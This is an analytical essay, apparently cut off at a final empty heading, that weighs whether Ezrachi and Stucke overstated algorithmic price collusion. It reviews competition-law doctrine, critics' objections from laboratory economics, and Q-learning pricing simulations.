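# Did Ariel Ezrachi overstate algorithmic collusion? The sceptics and the evidence

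## What Ezrachi and Stucke claimed, 2015 to 2017

Pricing algorithms are programs that set or recommend a firm's prices, by fixed rules or by learning from results. Since 2015 Ariel Ezrachi, professor of competition law at the University of Oxford, has warned that such programs could keep prices high across a market without any agreement that a court could punish. His co-author is Maurice Stucke, a law professor at the University of Tennessee and a former antitrust prosecutor at the US Department of Justice. Critics replied that the danger had not been measured, was unlikely or raised no new legal problem.

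Ezrachi and Stucke first circulated the argument as a working paper in 2015. Their book *Virtual Competition* (2016) presented it to a wider public, and their article *Artificial Intelligence & Collusion* (2017) gave the fullest legal version. Mehra (2016), in *Antitrust and the Robo-Seller*, also warned early on that software would be better than people at reaching high prices without communication.

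### Explicit and tacit collusion

Explicit collusion means that competitors agree, by some communication, to keep prices high. Competition authorities across the world condemn it, and in the United States executives go to prison for it. American courts treat price-fixing as illegal in itself ("per se"), even if it fails to raise prices. A prosecutor must prove that the agreement existed and that the defendant knowingly joined it.

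Tacit collusion produces the same high prices without an agreement. Each competitor acts alone, watching the others and responding to them. Lawyers also call this conscious parallelism, and it is generally legal. The classic example is a petrol station in a remote town that follows the prices of the station across the street without communicating with it. Ezrachi and Stucke use this example in a later article, *Sustainable and Unchallenged Algorithmic Tacit Collusion* (2020).

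Economists judge whether a price is high by comparing it with a competitive benchmark. This is the price at which each firm does best for itself in a single round, given what its rivals charge (in game theory, the one-shot Nash equilibrium). Any price above the benchmark is supracompetitive, whatever the cause. For example, pricing software once raised an Amazon listing for a book about flies to about $23.7 million without anyone intending it.

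Courts punish agreements on price but not high prices themselves, for two reasons. First, a firm that takes a rival's price into account is doing what any sensible seller does, and judges will not condemn it for that. Second, it is hard to say what a court should order instead. A judge can forbid executives to discuss prices, but forbidding a firm to react to its rivals' prices would also stop it from matching their discounts. At a US Federal Trade Commission hearing, the agency's Bruce Hoffman asked whether the remedy would be to make companies program their algorithms "to behave irrationally" (*Competition and Consumer Protection in the 21st Century*, 2018). Authorities therefore deal with tacit collusion mostly in advance, by blocking mergers that would make it more likely.

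### The four scenarios

Ezrachi and Stucke described four ways software could play a part in collusion, starting with the one that relies mostly on humans.

They called that one Messenger. Executives agree to fix prices, then use software to carry out the agreement, watch for cheats and punish them. There is a clear intent and an actual agreement, so the law applies easily. Two small cases about posters are examples. In April 2015 the US government charged David Topkins, a former executive of an online poster seller, with fixing prices on Amazon Marketplace between September 2013 and January 2014. According to the Department of Justice's *Former E-Commerce Executive Charged with Price Fixing*, Topkins and his co-conspirators agreed to fix prices, adopted particular pricing algorithms and wrote code to make the software follow the agreement. He agreed to plead guilty and pay a $20,000 fine.

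Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) found a similar agreement between two poster sellers, Trod of Birmingham and GB eye of Sheffield. It found that from March 2011 to July 2015 the two had an understanding not to undercut each other on Amazon's UK site when no third seller was cheaper. Each firm configured automated repricing software to do this, according to the CMA's *Online seller admits breaking competition law*. The CMA (2016) fined Trod £163,371 and gave GB eye immunity for reporting the cartel. In both countries the offence was the agreement between people, which the software only carried out.

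In the Hub and Spoke scenario, competitors use the same algorithm or hand their pricing to the same outside vendor. Each signs its own contract with the vendor and need not communicate with the others, so the hard question is whether these contracts together amount to an agreement among the competitors. The legal model is a 1939 US Supreme Court case in which a cinema owner approached eight film distributors one at a time and told each that the others would get the same invitation. The Court held that this could tie all of them into one conspiracy. Ezrachi and Stucke argued that a vendor would create the same kind of conspiracy if it designed its software to help its clients collude. Without such a design, a court would weigh harms against benefits under the more forgiving rule of reason, and evidence of the firms' intent would help it decide. Their example was Uber, whose drivers all charge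 the fare that one algorithm sets and cannot discount it, although Ezrachi told ProMarket (2016) that "we have nothing against Uber". Lawsuits over shared pricing software have since brought this scenario before the courts.

Messenger and Hub and Spoke drew broad agreement. The quarrel is over Predictable Agent and Digital Eye.

In Predictable Agent, each firm independently installs software that follows its rivals' price rises and responds to their cuts. The people involved know that prices may settle above the competitive level if everyone installs similar software, and they may well want that, but they have not agreed to anything. Ezrachi and Stucke compare this to a blackjack table where one player counts cards with a computer, and anyone who wants to compete with that player will want a computer too.

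It is doubtful that the law reaches this. The main US statute against cartels requires an agreement. Section 5 of the FTC Act, which forbids unfair practices, does not, but the FTC lost two important cases, *Boise Cascade* and *Ethyl*, when it tried to use the section without one. After *Ethyl*, if the FTC could not prove an agreement, it would have to show something like an anticompetitive purpose or the lack of any legitimate business reason. Internal emails are therefore important evidence. Ezrachi and Stucke's example comes from share trading. Athena Capital Research named an algorithm Gravy, its staff wrote to each other about "owning the game", and in 2014 it paid a $1 million penalty over charges that it had manipulated closing prices. Ezrachi and Stucke added that other companies can learn to be more careful in their emails.

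In the Digital Eye scenario, there is no intent to collude either. A firm gives self-learning software a target, such as maximum profit, and forbids it to do anything illegal. The software tries out prices, keeps the profitable ones, and may arrive at tacit collusion with rival firms' software. This is autonomous algorithmic collusion, meaning tacit collusion that learning algorithms reach without anyone designing or telling them to collude. The owners cannot predict whether it will happen or how long it will last, and they may not recognise it afterwards, since a rise in profit could equally come from lower costs or better-aimed discounts. Ezrachi and Stucke's table of the four scenarios lists liability for Digital Eye as "unclear". *The Algorithmic Antitrust Paradox* (Sethi, 2026) still divides algorithmic tacit collusion into Predictable Agent and Digital Eye.

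### Why speed matters

The argument's central economic question is whether firms that already charge a high price would gain by undercutting it. Theorists call this the stability problem.

Suppose a firm earns 10 a day while it and its rivals all charge a high price. If it cuts its price, it takes customers from them and earns 18 a day until they match the cut, then 6 a day afterwards. Over 30 days, keeping the high price earns 300. If rivals take 20 days to react, cutting earns 20 × 18 + 10 × 6 = 420, so the firm cuts its price. If they take one day, cutting earns 18 + 29 × 6 = 192, so it keeps its price high. If they take *d* days, cutting earns 18*d* + 6(30 − *d*), which is more than 300 only if *d* is greater than 10.

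Ezrachi and Stucke remember supermarket clerks stamping prices on tins, when a price change took weeks or months to carry out. Online sellers can now change prices in milliseconds, so rivals can match a discount before the discounter builds a reputation for low prices. Pricing software also lacks the fear of prison and the anger behind some price wars, both of which can upset a human cartel.

Speed also makes it less risky for a firm to raise prices. Firms used to announce an increase perhaps thirty days ahead and wait to see whether rivals followed. A program can raise a price, see how they respond and reverse the increase within seconds, before many customers have left.

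The worked example assumes that everyone starts at the high price. Critics soon pressed the coordination problem, which is how rivals reach a high price when several are possible and nobody may discuss them. In these years, Ezrachi and Stucke's main answer was that firms could signal quickly. They also suggested that similar programs could easily predict each other. Their answer to this problem seems to me the weaker half of the argument.

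### Where they expected it

Ezrachi and Stucke did not expect the mechanism to work everywhere. The markets at risk, in their account, have these features:

- a few large sellers with similar products;
- prices and other key terms that rivals' software can monitor;
- a credible way to punish a discounter;
- no entrants, outside competitors or powerful buyers able to break the pattern;
- collusion that pays better than competition, which may fail where low prices bring in far more sales.

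Ezrachi and Stucke set out all but the last of these in *Algorithmic Collusion* (2017), a note for an OECD meeting, and added the last in the 2020 article. Most of the list comes from the European Commission's ordinary merger guidelines. Their new claim was that software strengthens the monitoring and the punishment, and so tips some markets that were just short of tacit collusion into it.

A common maxim among economists is that tacit collusion is frequent with two sellers, rare with three and almost unknown with four or more. In their OECD note, Ezrachi and Stucke suggested that algorithms could extend it to markets with five or six large firms. They cited three studies of petrol stations after governments put pump prices online. In Chile, stations' margins rose by 10% on average, though they rose least, and in places fell, where customers searched hard for low prices. In Germany, petrol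 prices rose by about 1.2 to 3.3 euro cents compared with a control group. In Perth, Australia, BP gradually led six big sellers into a stable pattern of high margins.

These studies are evidence about transparency. Ezrachi and Stucke make the step from transparency to algorithms themselves, and they introduce it with the word "imagine". In Perth, the pattern took twelve years to settle. That leaves plenty of room for software to speed up coordination, but it also suggests that coordination is hard even when every rival's price is on a government website.

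### The hedges and the alarm

Ezrachi and Stucke hedged their claims. In the OECD note, they wrote that algorithmic tacit collusion "will not affect every (or even most) markets". In the 2017 article, they wrote that self-learning machines may arrive at conscious parallelism, "or they may not". Stucke told the FTC hearing that Digital Eye was "probably more in the future". They were also cautious about remedies, leaning towards market investigations and towards no liability for Digital Eye without clear evidence of intent.

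The same texts contain much stronger language. Ezrachi and Stucke open the OECD note with algorithms working "in stealth mode to stabilize and dampen market competition", and write that once their conditions hold, "one would expect tacit collusion". By 2020 this had become "tacit collusion is likelier". They end the 2017 article by warning of "higher prices, and greater wealth inequality" and telling policy-makers to recognise "the dwindling relevance of traditional antitrust concepts". The book's chapter on Predictable Agent is titled "Tacit Collusion on Steroids".

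Some readers took up the book's warning but not its conditions. In *Priceless*, a review of the book, Nalebuff (2016) called the self-taught version of collusion "scariest of all". He thought it made sense that computers left alone would work out how to collude, and concluded that authorities would have no way to punish them under existing law.

That passage combines three claims, each of which could be overstated separately. The first is that learning algorithms can reach tacit collusion on their own. Ezrachi and Stucke had run no experiment and put this forward as a possibility, based on economic reasoning and, Stucke said, conversations with computer scientists. The second is about how many real markets are affected. They said a minority and, beyond the suggestion about five or six firms, gave no estimate. The third, that there is a gap in the law, is the best supported, because courts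 had accepted that tacit collusion is legal long before anyone automated it. Even if algorithms collude readily in a laboratory, few real markets might meet the conditions for it, and a real gap in the law would matter little if it affected hardly any firm's prices.

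## The sceptics' case and Ezrachi's reply, 2017 to 2020

The critics raised two objections, and either could be right even if the other was wrong. Thibault Schrepel, a competition lawyer, argued that nobody had measured the harm and that the law needed no overhaul. The economists Kai-Uwe Kühn, Steven Tadelis and Ulrich Schwalbe doubted that competitors, human or automated, would often settle on a high price without communicating.

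### Schrepel and the missing cases

Schrepel (2017), in *Here's why algorithms are NOT (really) a thing*, granted that readers learn a lot from *Virtual Competition*, but compared the literature around it to "legal sci-fi". He complained that writers on the subject never put a figure on the damage to consumers. He searched the legal database Westlaw for American antitrust cases that mentioned algorithms, and found that their number had been stable since 2007 and that several mentioned algorithms only once.

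In *The Fundamental Unimportance of Algorithmic Collusion for Antitrust Law* (2020), Schrepel searched for "algorithms" together with "Sherman Act § 1", the main American ban on cartels, and found 13 cases, hardly any of them about algorithmic collusion. A search for "algorithmic collusion" found no cases, while Google Scholar listed 141 academic articles on it since January 2017. He also found no estimate from competition agencies or the OECD of how often it occurs. Schrepel attributed the gap between articles and cases to publication bias, by which he meant that scholars exaggerate a subject because it draws attention, and he thought this was leading agencies to misdirect their resources.

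The complaint about measurement was fair, but the case count is much weaker evidence. A plaintiff has to allege something unlawful, and Ezrachi and Stucke's point was that tacit collusion is legal. Even if it were widespread, a search of court records would turn up almost no cases.

Timo Klein, an economist who had run his own simulations of pricing algorithms, made a similar reply. Klein (2020), in *(Mis)understanding Algorithmic Collusion*, wrote that "an absence of proof is not the same as a proof of absence". He also called the shortage of cases "perhaps even suspicious", since collusion by software looks easy and profitable and firms may have become better at hiding it. That second argument is weak, because if few cases are a sign of concealment, no count could reassure anybody. Klein was more convincing when he conceded that evidence from real markets was thin and asked for market studies.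 He also thought immediate concern about fully autonomous collusion would be "overblown".

### Old wine in new bottles

Schrepel also argued that algorithmic collusion, even if common, would legally be "old wine in new bottles", a more elegant way of doing what cartels have done for centuries. In 2017 he borrowed the American judge Frank Easterbrook's joke about "the law of the horse", that a course collecting every case about horses, from sales to kicks, would teach less than a course on general rules. Schrepel saw two remaining problems, neither of them fundamental: detecting the collusion, and deciding who is liable when an algorithm adopts an anti-competitive practice on its own. He had no doubt that lawyers could assign the blame to the user, the maker or even the algorithm.

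This assumes that there is some liability to assign. There is when people agree to fix prices and use software to do it. But Joseph Harrington, an economist at the University of Pennsylvania, argued in *Developing Competition Law for Collusion by Autonomous Artificial Agents* (2019) that there is none under section 1 of the Sherman Act when software comes to collude on its own. He noted that an American court looks for a mutual understanding among firms to restrict competition, and some overt act of communication behind it. Two managers who independently install learning software and cannot predict what it will do have no such understanding. If each later discovers that the other uses such software too, that still does not mean they foresaw the result.

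Harrington used the philosopher John Searle's Chinese room to consider whether the programs could have an understanding of their own. In this thought experiment, a man who knows no Chinese gives correct answers by following written rules for handling Chinese symbols, without understanding a word. Even someone who rejects Searle's conclusion would have to show that each program grasps what the other is doing and why, and Harrington doubted that a court would accept this. Requiring programmers to build in compliance with the Sherman Act would not help either, because courts read the act as forbidding firms to communicate in order to collude, and software that coordinates through prices alone already complies.

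Klein recounts that Maureen Ohlhausen, then acting head of the US Federal Trade Commission, had suggested replacing the word "algorithm" with "a guy named Bob" and asking whether Bob has broken the law. This test does not close the gap, because a Bob who watches a rival's prices and matches them without speaking to the rival has done nothing illegal.

Sethi disagrees with Harrington about existing law. Sethi argues that courts tolerate ordinary tacit collusion for two practical reasons: they cannot tell from prices alone whether firms are colluding, and they have no sensible order to give. With software, an expert can read the code or run it in a simulation, and a judge can forbid a particular feature without setting prices. Sethi would therefore treat the use of a collusive algorithm as a "tacit agreement", a category that covers avoidable acts short of an explicit deal. In one precedent,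 a Washington estate agent told competitors at a private dinner that he would raise his commission from six to seven per cent whatever they did, and several of them followed.

The precedent fits autonomous software poorly, because the estate agent spoke to his rivals, whereas the owners of self-taught programs need not signal to anyone. Sethi acknowledges that most courts and scholars have assumed the opposite. Schrepel's "old wine" is therefore a good description of human cartels that use software, but applying it to autonomous collusion depends on a reading of the law that is not yet generally accepted.

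Harrington wanted a new rule: an outright ban on pricing algorithms that support high prices by rewarding rivals for keeping theirs high and punishing them for cutting. He judged any such ban by a ratio:

P(banned, if the algorithm is collusive) ÷ P(banned, if it is competitive)

The higher the ratio, the better the ban separates the two. At the FTC hearing in November 2018, Kühn doubted that anyone could separate them well. He said that sellers in very competitive markets also respond to price cuts by cutting their own prices, and that nobody can tell whether a rule is collusive without knowing which rival algorithms its designers had in mind. Harrington replied that collusion is a distinct pattern of reward and punishment, not just slightly weaker competition. Kühn's doubt also applies to Sethi, who relies on much the same tests as Harrington and seems too confident that enforcement would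 not deter honest pricing.

In the same 2020 article, Schrepel called collusion through blockchains urgent because he expected existing law to be mostly ineffective against it, though he granted that nobody had quantified that problem either. By that reasoning, the legal gap Harrington describes would make autonomous collusion urgent too.

### Kühn and Tadelis on coordination

Kühn, a former chief economist of the European Commission's competition department, and Tadelis, an economist at the University of California, Berkeley, presented their objection in conference slides in 2017. Ezrachi and Stucke had joked about two neural networks that meet one Nash equilibrium online and strike up a silent friendship. Klein quotes Kühn and Tadelis's version, in which the networks meet a continuum of equilibria and "say 'huh?'".

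Kühn explained at the FTC hearing that economists have a well-developed theory of the stability problem but very little on the coordination problem, because it is hard to model how people reach a common understanding. They therefore cannot determine from theory how likely collusion is.

Suppose two firms each choose a high or a low price, and count their profits over the long run, after any retaliation. If both price high, they earn 10 each. If both price low, they earn 6 each. If one prices high and the other low, the high-priced firm earns 0 and the low-priced firm earns 8. These payoffs solve the stability problem, since a firm that undercuts a high-priced rival earns 8 instead of 10. But the low price is also stable, because a firm that raises its price alone earns 0 instead of 6.

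Let *p* be the probability a firm assigns to its rival pricing high. Pricing high earns the firm 10*p* on average. Pricing low earns 8*p* + 6(1 − *p*), or 6 + 2*p*. Pricing high is better only if *p* is above 75%. If the firm has two rivals who decide independently, and both must price high, each must be more than about 87% likely to do so, because 0.87 × 0.87 is about 0.75. Ezrachi and Stucke thought software might extend tacit collusion to markets of five firms, where each of the four rivals would have to be more than about 93% likely to price high.

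Even a perfectly rational firm that knows its rival is perfectly rational cannot deduce which of the two outcomes the rival expects. This was Kühn's answer to the idea that software would collude better than people because it pursues profit more consistently. He also cited game theory from the early 1990s in which strategies evolve over time, rather as in a genetic algorithm. This process tends to select the "risk-dominant" outcome. In the two-firm example, that is the low price, because it earns an average of 7 against a rival equally likely to choose either price, while the high price earns 5.

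Ezrachi and Stucke's argument about speed has some force here, because a price rise that a firm can quickly reverse costs it little if rivals do not follow. If the 0 in the example is changed to 5, the firm needs to be only a little more than one-third confident that its rival will follow, rather than 75% confident. However, Kühn reported that announcing prices was not enough in laboratory markets, because players had to learn a whole plan, including what would happen if somebody cheated.

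Those laboratory markets were Kühn's main evidence. Experimenters put people in the role of competing sellers and control whether they can talk. With three or more players and no communication, Kühn told the FTC, collusion is "very rare". Pairs often manage it in games with two strategies each, but many fail once they have more prices to choose from or limited capacity. In his own early experiment on mergers, he "couldn't get the guys to tacitly collude", but as soon as they could communicate, the theory worked perfectly. In a later experiment, he analysed what players told each other and found that the effective messages were conditional threats. It could take a long conversation before the other player saw why a threat made sense.

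In an experiment by Miguel Fonseca and Hans-Theo Normann, which Ezrachi and Stucke cite in a footnote, groups that had colluded with regular communication kept their prices high after they could no longer talk. Firms may therefore need to talk only at the start.

All of this evidence is about people. Kühn extended it to software by analogy, and said he had seen algorithms collude only in very simple games. This was a fair report of what he knew in late 2018, but one good experiment could overturn his conclusion.

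### Schwalbe and the computer scientists

Schwalbe (2018), in *Algorithms, Machine Learning, and Collusion*, combined the laboratory evidence with computer-science research on cooperation between algorithms. He wrote that legal scholars had generally assumed algorithmic collusion was "exceptionally easy". He judged it far more difficult, and "not a particularly relevant competitive concern at present". He also noted that algorithms can learn to communicate in limited ways. This counts against his conclusion, because silent laboratory groups lack communication. His description of legal scholars fits Ezrachi and Stucke poorly, since they had hedged their claims.

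Ai Deng, an economist at the consultancy Bates White, told the FTC hearing that collusion is technically difficult for an algorithm, which has to cooperate with opponents it knows nothing about and deter those who would exploit it. AI researchers had found that learning programs often defected even where cooperation would have earned them more in the long run. Deng concluded that a reliable ability to collude would probably have to be designed in deliberately, in which case investigators could look for evidence of it in design documents and marketing material.

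Learning can also be slow. In an early simulation that Harrington summarises, two programs with only two prices to choose from took an average of 165,000 rounds to learn to collude. That would take about 115 days if they reset prices every minute, which Harrington did not consider necessarily a long time, but about 450 years if they reset prices once a day.

Two economists at the FTC hearing made arguments that went against Ezrachi and Stucke's claims about speed and transparency. Deng cited theoretical work in which a cartel becomes very hard to sustain when firms can change output quickly and information arrives continuously. The cartel's members may therefore do better to delay the information deliberately. It is unclear how far this applies to posted retail prices, which rivals can read directly. Rosa Abrantes-Metz expected fiercer competition, because shoppers can compare prices easily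 too. She cited retail profit margins of 0.5 to 3.5%, the lowest of any industry. But an average across retailers could easily hide high margins in the few concentrated markets that Ezrachi and Stucke had in mind.

### Ezrachi and Stucke's reply

Ezrachi and Stucke replied to their critics in *Sustainable and Unchallenged Algorithmic Tacit Collusion*, first circulated in 2018. They understood the critics to argue that firms cannot sustain collusion without communication, and in a footnote they attributed this view to Schwalbe, Kühn and Tadelis, and Schrepel. In the 2017 post cited there, Schrepel asked how common the problem was and did not make that argument. Ezrachi and Stucke gave no estimate of how common it was in their reply.

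Ezrachi and Stucke argued mainly from the law. Courts in America and Europe accept that a few firms can keep prices high without communicating. In 2015 a US appeals court ruled for phone companies accused of fixing the price of text messages, because each might have decided independently that it was better off with a higher price. The judge was Richard Posner, who in 1969 had thought it "improbable" that sellers could keep prices above cost for long without explicit communication. Competition agencies also block mergers because they fear tacit collusion afterwards. Ezrachi and Stucke reasoned that if parallel prices usually resulted from secret talks, courts would by now presume that such talks had taken place.

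Courts' presumptions are weak evidence of how markets behave. When a court rules for the defendants, it decides that the plaintiff failed to prove an agreement, not that none existed. Judges also leave tacit collusion alone because they cannot think of a workable order to stop it, which would be true however common tacit collusion was. Ezrachi and Stucke quote the Supreme Court's description of tacit collusion in *Brooke Group* (1993), but Sethi notes that the Court, in the same case, compared it to a minuet that is "most difficult to compose and to perform". Merger policy is not much better evidence, because Ezrachi and Stucke themselves say that agencies lack good models of when a merger will lead to collusion.

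Their criticism of the laboratory evidence is stronger. Test subjects meet for a few hours, while firms in a real industry watch each other for years and learn from many small signals how their rivals behave. Ezrachi and Stucke call this "industry awareness" and suggest that it can take the place of talking. This is a good reason not to apply Kühn's three-player result directly to real markets. However, it helps their case more for software that managers program to follow rivals than for software that learns from nothing, because managers can build their years of experience into a program.

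Ezrachi and Stucke also chose a laboratory experiment to cite, in which Nan Zhou and colleagues had people play 600 rounds against an algorithm built to push its opponent into collusion. Collusion was nearly complete by rounds 300 to 400. It took about 400 rounds to establish, compared with about 800 between two humans. This is good evidence that a firm could design such a program, but it has little bearing on Kühn's objection, which concerned three or more sellers and software that nobody designed to collude.

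They then argued that the sceptics' claim would have an unwelcome legal consequence. If firms could not collude without communicating, a court that saw parallel high prices among three or more sellers could infer an illegal agreement from the prices alone. Firms that had never communicated would have to prove it, or price irrationally to stay safe. This argument works only against the claim that collusion without communication is "impossible", whereas Kühn had called it "very rare" and Schwalbe "difficult". A sceptic can consistently reject a presumption of guilt, because even if firms had secretly communicated in three out of four such markets, the presumption would still condemn the innocent firms in the fourth. In any case, an unwelcome legal consequence would not make the economic claim false.

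Ezrachi and Stucke's last argument was about the pricing software that firms buy. If petrol stations had been keeping prices high through secret talks that courts never detected, they would hold what the pair called a "golden ticket" and would have little reason to hand pricing to software that could not join the talks. Firms in a comfortable market would not buy a learning program that might start a price war, either. Ezrachi and Stucke found vendors that promised to prevent an all-out price war, but none that advertised their software's ability to win one.

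But firms have other reasons to buy pricing software. As far as Harrington knew, they had automated pricing for efficiency, not to promote collusion. A firm may also buy software because its rivals will otherwise outpace it, even if everyone ends up with thinner margins. Ezrachi and Stucke's own blackjack comparison follows this logic. Advertisements are evidence of what buyers want, but they don't show what the software achieves, and Ezrachi and Stucke allowed that the claims might be "marketing hype".

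A narrower version of the argument holds up better. Ezrachi and Stucke wrote that if learning programs cannot sustain collusion by themselves, firms in concentrated markets will train them to do so or stay with simple programs that follow price rises and punish cuts. Deng also expected collusion to require deliberate design. The remaining dispute is whether the law can reach a firm that designs such a program alone. Ezrachi and Stucke thought it could not. Kühn told the FTC that trying to design one would leave witnesses inside the firm, much as a cartel does, and that authorities could forbid competitors to share their algorithms. But he granted that designing a program to collude might not count as typical communication, and that one might want to widen the rules "a little".

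Their best evidence that software could collude without being designed to came from early simulations by Emilio Calvano and colleagues, in which self-learning programs kept prices above the competitive benchmark without communicating. The researchers first tested two programs, then reported similar results with three, the number at which Kühn's human players had usually failed to collude.

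## Experiments with learning algorithms, 2018 to 2026

*Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) presents in full the simulations run by four economists, mostly based at the University of Bologna. These simulations became the main evidence that software can learn to collude by itself, and most later research repeats, extends or criticises them.

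### The Bologna experiment

Two sellers offer similar products that each cost 1 to make. Buyers can choose either product or neither. If the sellers charge p₁ and p₂, seller 1 sells

q₁ = e^((2 − p₁)/0.25) ÷ [e^((2 − p₁)/0.25) + e^((2 − p₂)/0.25) + 1]

and likewise for seller 2. A cheaper product sells more, but a small discount does not capture the whole market. The competitive benchmark is a price of about 1.473, and the monopoly price, which maximises the sellers' joint profit, is about 1.925. Each seller's program picks one of 15 evenly spaced prices between about 1.43 and 1.97, at the same moment as its rival.

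The programs use Q-learning, a trial-and-error method that keeps a running estimate of how much each action is worth in each situation. They remember only the two prices from the previous round, so there are 15 × 15 = 225 possible situations. With 15 prices to choose from in each, a program keeps 3,375 estimates. After every round it updates one of them:

new Q(s, a) = (1 − α) × old Q(s, a) + α × [π + δ × max Q(s′, a′)]

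Here *s* is the situation, *a* the price charged, π the profit earned and *s′* the situation that follows. The last term is the program's highest estimate in *s′*. In the main experiment α, the weight on new information, is 0.15, and δ, the value of next round's profit relative to this round's, is 0.95. Suppose the old estimate is 6, the program earns 0.32, and its highest estimate in the next situation is 6.4. The new estimate is 0.85 × 6 + 0.15 × (0.32 + 0.95 × 6.4) = 6.06.

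To test different prices, the program picks one at random with probability e^(−βt) in round *t*, where β is 0.000004. This probability is 67% after 100,000 rounds and about 2% after a million. In the other rounds, the program charges the price with the highest estimate. It starts with no information about demand or its rival and is programmed only to maximise profit.

Calvano and colleagues measured the outcome by the profit gain:

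profit gain = (average profit − competitive profit) ÷ (monopoly profit − competitive profit)

The profit gain is 0 under competition and 1 (or 100%) under perfect collusion. In this market, each seller earns 0.2230 at the competitive price and 0.3375 at the monopoly price. In one common result, both programs charged about 1.78 and earned 0.3230 each. The profit gain is then (0.3230 − 0.2230) ÷ (0.3375 − 0.2230), or about 87%. The price is only about two-thirds of the way from competition to monopoly, because profits rise little as the price nears the monopoly level. Buyers pay about 21% more than under competition.

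Across 1,000 runs, the average profit gain was 85% with two firms, 64% with three and 56% with four. The three-firm average rose to about 75% when the programs explored for longer.

### The forced price cut

A high price alone does not prove collusion, because the programs may have failed to learn that a lower price would be more profitable. Calvano and colleagues give the example of a 2008 study by the computer scientists Ludo Waltman and Uzay Kaymak. Its learning programs held back output, which raised prices, even when they had no memory and so could not punish a rival for an earlier price cut.

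The Bologna group therefore waited until the programs had settled, then forced one of them to undercut the other for a single round. The rival cut its own price by about 13%, for example from 1.78 to roughly 1.54. Both programs then returned to their earlier prices, usually within five to seven rounds. Undercutting reduced the discounted profits of the firm that did it in more than 95% of cases, typically by 3 to 4%.

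The group also tested whether collusion went away when it was no longer rational. They lowered δ to 0.35, which gave future retaliation much less weight in the programs' decisions, and the profit gain fell to 16%. Rounding to the nearest available price could account for 12% by itself.

This answers much of Kühn and Tadelis's objection that competitors who do not communicate would rarely settle on a high price. The programs colluded without communicating, even when three or four of them competed. They did not need to deduce what a rival expected, because they could try out prices for hundreds of thousands of rounds.

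But the experiment gives little support to Ezrachi and Stucke's argument about speed. In a policy article the same year, *Algorithmic Collusion: A Real Problem for Competition Policy?*, the Bologna group argued that faster price changes would mostly not make collusion more likely if coordination is the real obstacle to it. They called autonomous collusion "a real risk, the seriousness of which is still difficult to assess".

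### Learning time and simple markets

The programs took between about 400,000 and several million rounds to settle, and 850,000 on average for mid-range settings. If they set one price an hour, that average would take 97 years. Profits started to rise much earlier, and a firm could train its program in a simulation before using it. But when Calvano and colleagues paired each trained program with a new partner, the profit gain dropped from 85% to about 20%. The gain recovered in less than a tenth of the original learning time, which was still tens of thousands of rounds.

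Arnoud den Boer, Janusz Meylahn and Maarten Pieter Schinkel made learning time central to their critique, *Artificial Collusion*. They found that Q-learning reaches collusive strategies only on timescales too long to matter to the firm's own objective. With a discount factor of 0.95 per round, profit 100 rounds away is worth 0.6% of profit today, and profit 850,000 rounds away is worth almost nothing. A firm with those preferences would not give up profit today for the learning. They also objected to the assumption that rivals are committed to the same algorithm. In the 2022 version, they saw "no immediate reason for alarm".

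Dorner (2021), in *Algorithmic collusion: A critical review*, made a similar case from computer science. More powerful learning systems also learn slowly. One that mastered Atari video games needed the equivalent of over 40 years of play. Training in a simulation does not easily solve this, because two programs that trained against slightly different strategies can be much worse at coordinating with each other. Dorner advised against new rules for self-learning software until there was better evidence, but thought that competitors sharing one pricing program might already justify legislation.

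Newer algorithms learn faster. Frick (2026), in *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing*, used a method called soft actor-critic, in which neural networks apply what they learn about one price to nearby prices. In the Bologna market, it took about 50,000 rounds to learn, or about six years at one price an hour. The collusion was also weaker. The average profit gain was about 30%, and a forced price cut was unprofitable in only 36% of tests. These results weaken Dorner's objection about speed, but six years is still a long time for a firm to experiment with live prices.

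The simulated market is also unusually stable. Calvano and colleagues tried several complications and found that most reduced collusion only modestly. When one of two firms had half the other's costs, for example, the profit gain was still 76%. Collusion fell most when a firm entered and left at random, which cut the profit gain to below 60% and made undercutting profitable in a sizeable fraction of cases. They tested each complication separately, but a real market has many at once.

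### Collusion or poor learning?

The most serious technical criticism is that the programs may not be colluding at all. A Q-learning program updates its estimate only for the price it charged. If undercutting happens to do badly in a few early trials, while the rival is still pricing at random, the program's estimate for lower prices will be too low. As exploration fades, the program stops trying those prices, so the estimate isn't corrected even when undercutting has become profitable. Its price can therefore stay high without any threat from the rival.

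John Asker, Chaim Fershtman and Ariel Pakes tested this by letting programs also update their estimates for prices they had not charged, using the profits those prices would have earned. According to the summary in *Learning to Charge More* (2025), these programs priced competitively, while programs that learned only from their own actions could stay close to monopoly prices. In a 2023 article, Ibrahim Abada and Xavier Lambin also traced seemingly collusive prices to poor exploration. A survey, *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* (2025), describes another study in which Q-learning programs that explored enough did not collude.

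The Bologna group replied that the type of exploration matters. In *Algorithmic collusion, genuine and spurious* (2021), Calzolari, Calvano and colleagues said that Asker's programs explored mechanically, whereas programs that explore at random learn genuinely collusive strategies. In a 2023 follow-up, *Algorithmic collusion: Genuine or spurious?*, the group accepted that learning programs sometimes reach high prices even where collusion is impossible by design, but still relied on the forced price cut to show that their own programs were different.

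Lopes de Moraes and De Losso examined that test in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence* (2026). They trained 1,024 pairs of programs in the Bologna market, switched learning off and repeated the forced price cut. The rival cut its price in 1,013 pairs, and the forced cut lost money in 92%, much as the Bologna group had found. Then they forced one program to raise its price to the monopoly level. In 960 pairs the rival responded with the same sharp price cut, although the increase had made it easier for both to earn more. Epivent and Lambin had found the same pattern earlier.

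The return to high prices was weak evidence too. With learning off, each of the 225 situations always leads to the same next one. In 914 pairs, all 225 eventually led back to a single high price or price cycle, so those pairs would return to high prices after any disturbance. Calvano and colleagues had anticipated this kind of objection. They pointed out that after a small forced cut both programs cut their prices further, which would be odd if they were simply returning to a stable state but makes sense as punishment. That argument is less persuasive now, because the same dip also follows a price rise.

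Lopes de Moraes and De Losso also calculated the best possible plan against each rival, which could include undercutting for many rounds. It raised profits by 17.5% on average. Calvano and colleagues had reported that in about half of their runs both programs were already responding optimally to each other, and that the average loss from imperfect choices was 0.2%. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso think this calculation covered only single-step changes. When they retrained five pairs of programs under Calvano and colleagues' stopping rule, the best plan still raised profits by 10.4%. Five pairs is a small sample, and a rival that kept learning might respond to prolonged undercutting. This is still good evidence that the retaliation is much weaker than it first looked.

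Buyers pay the high price either way, but the distinction affects how long that price would last, because a firm with a better program could profit by breaking the pattern. It also matters for the law. Harrington's proposed ban covers algorithms that reward high prices and punish cuts, but according to *Learning to Charge More*, tests for punishment can miss high prices that arise without it.

### Algorithms against people

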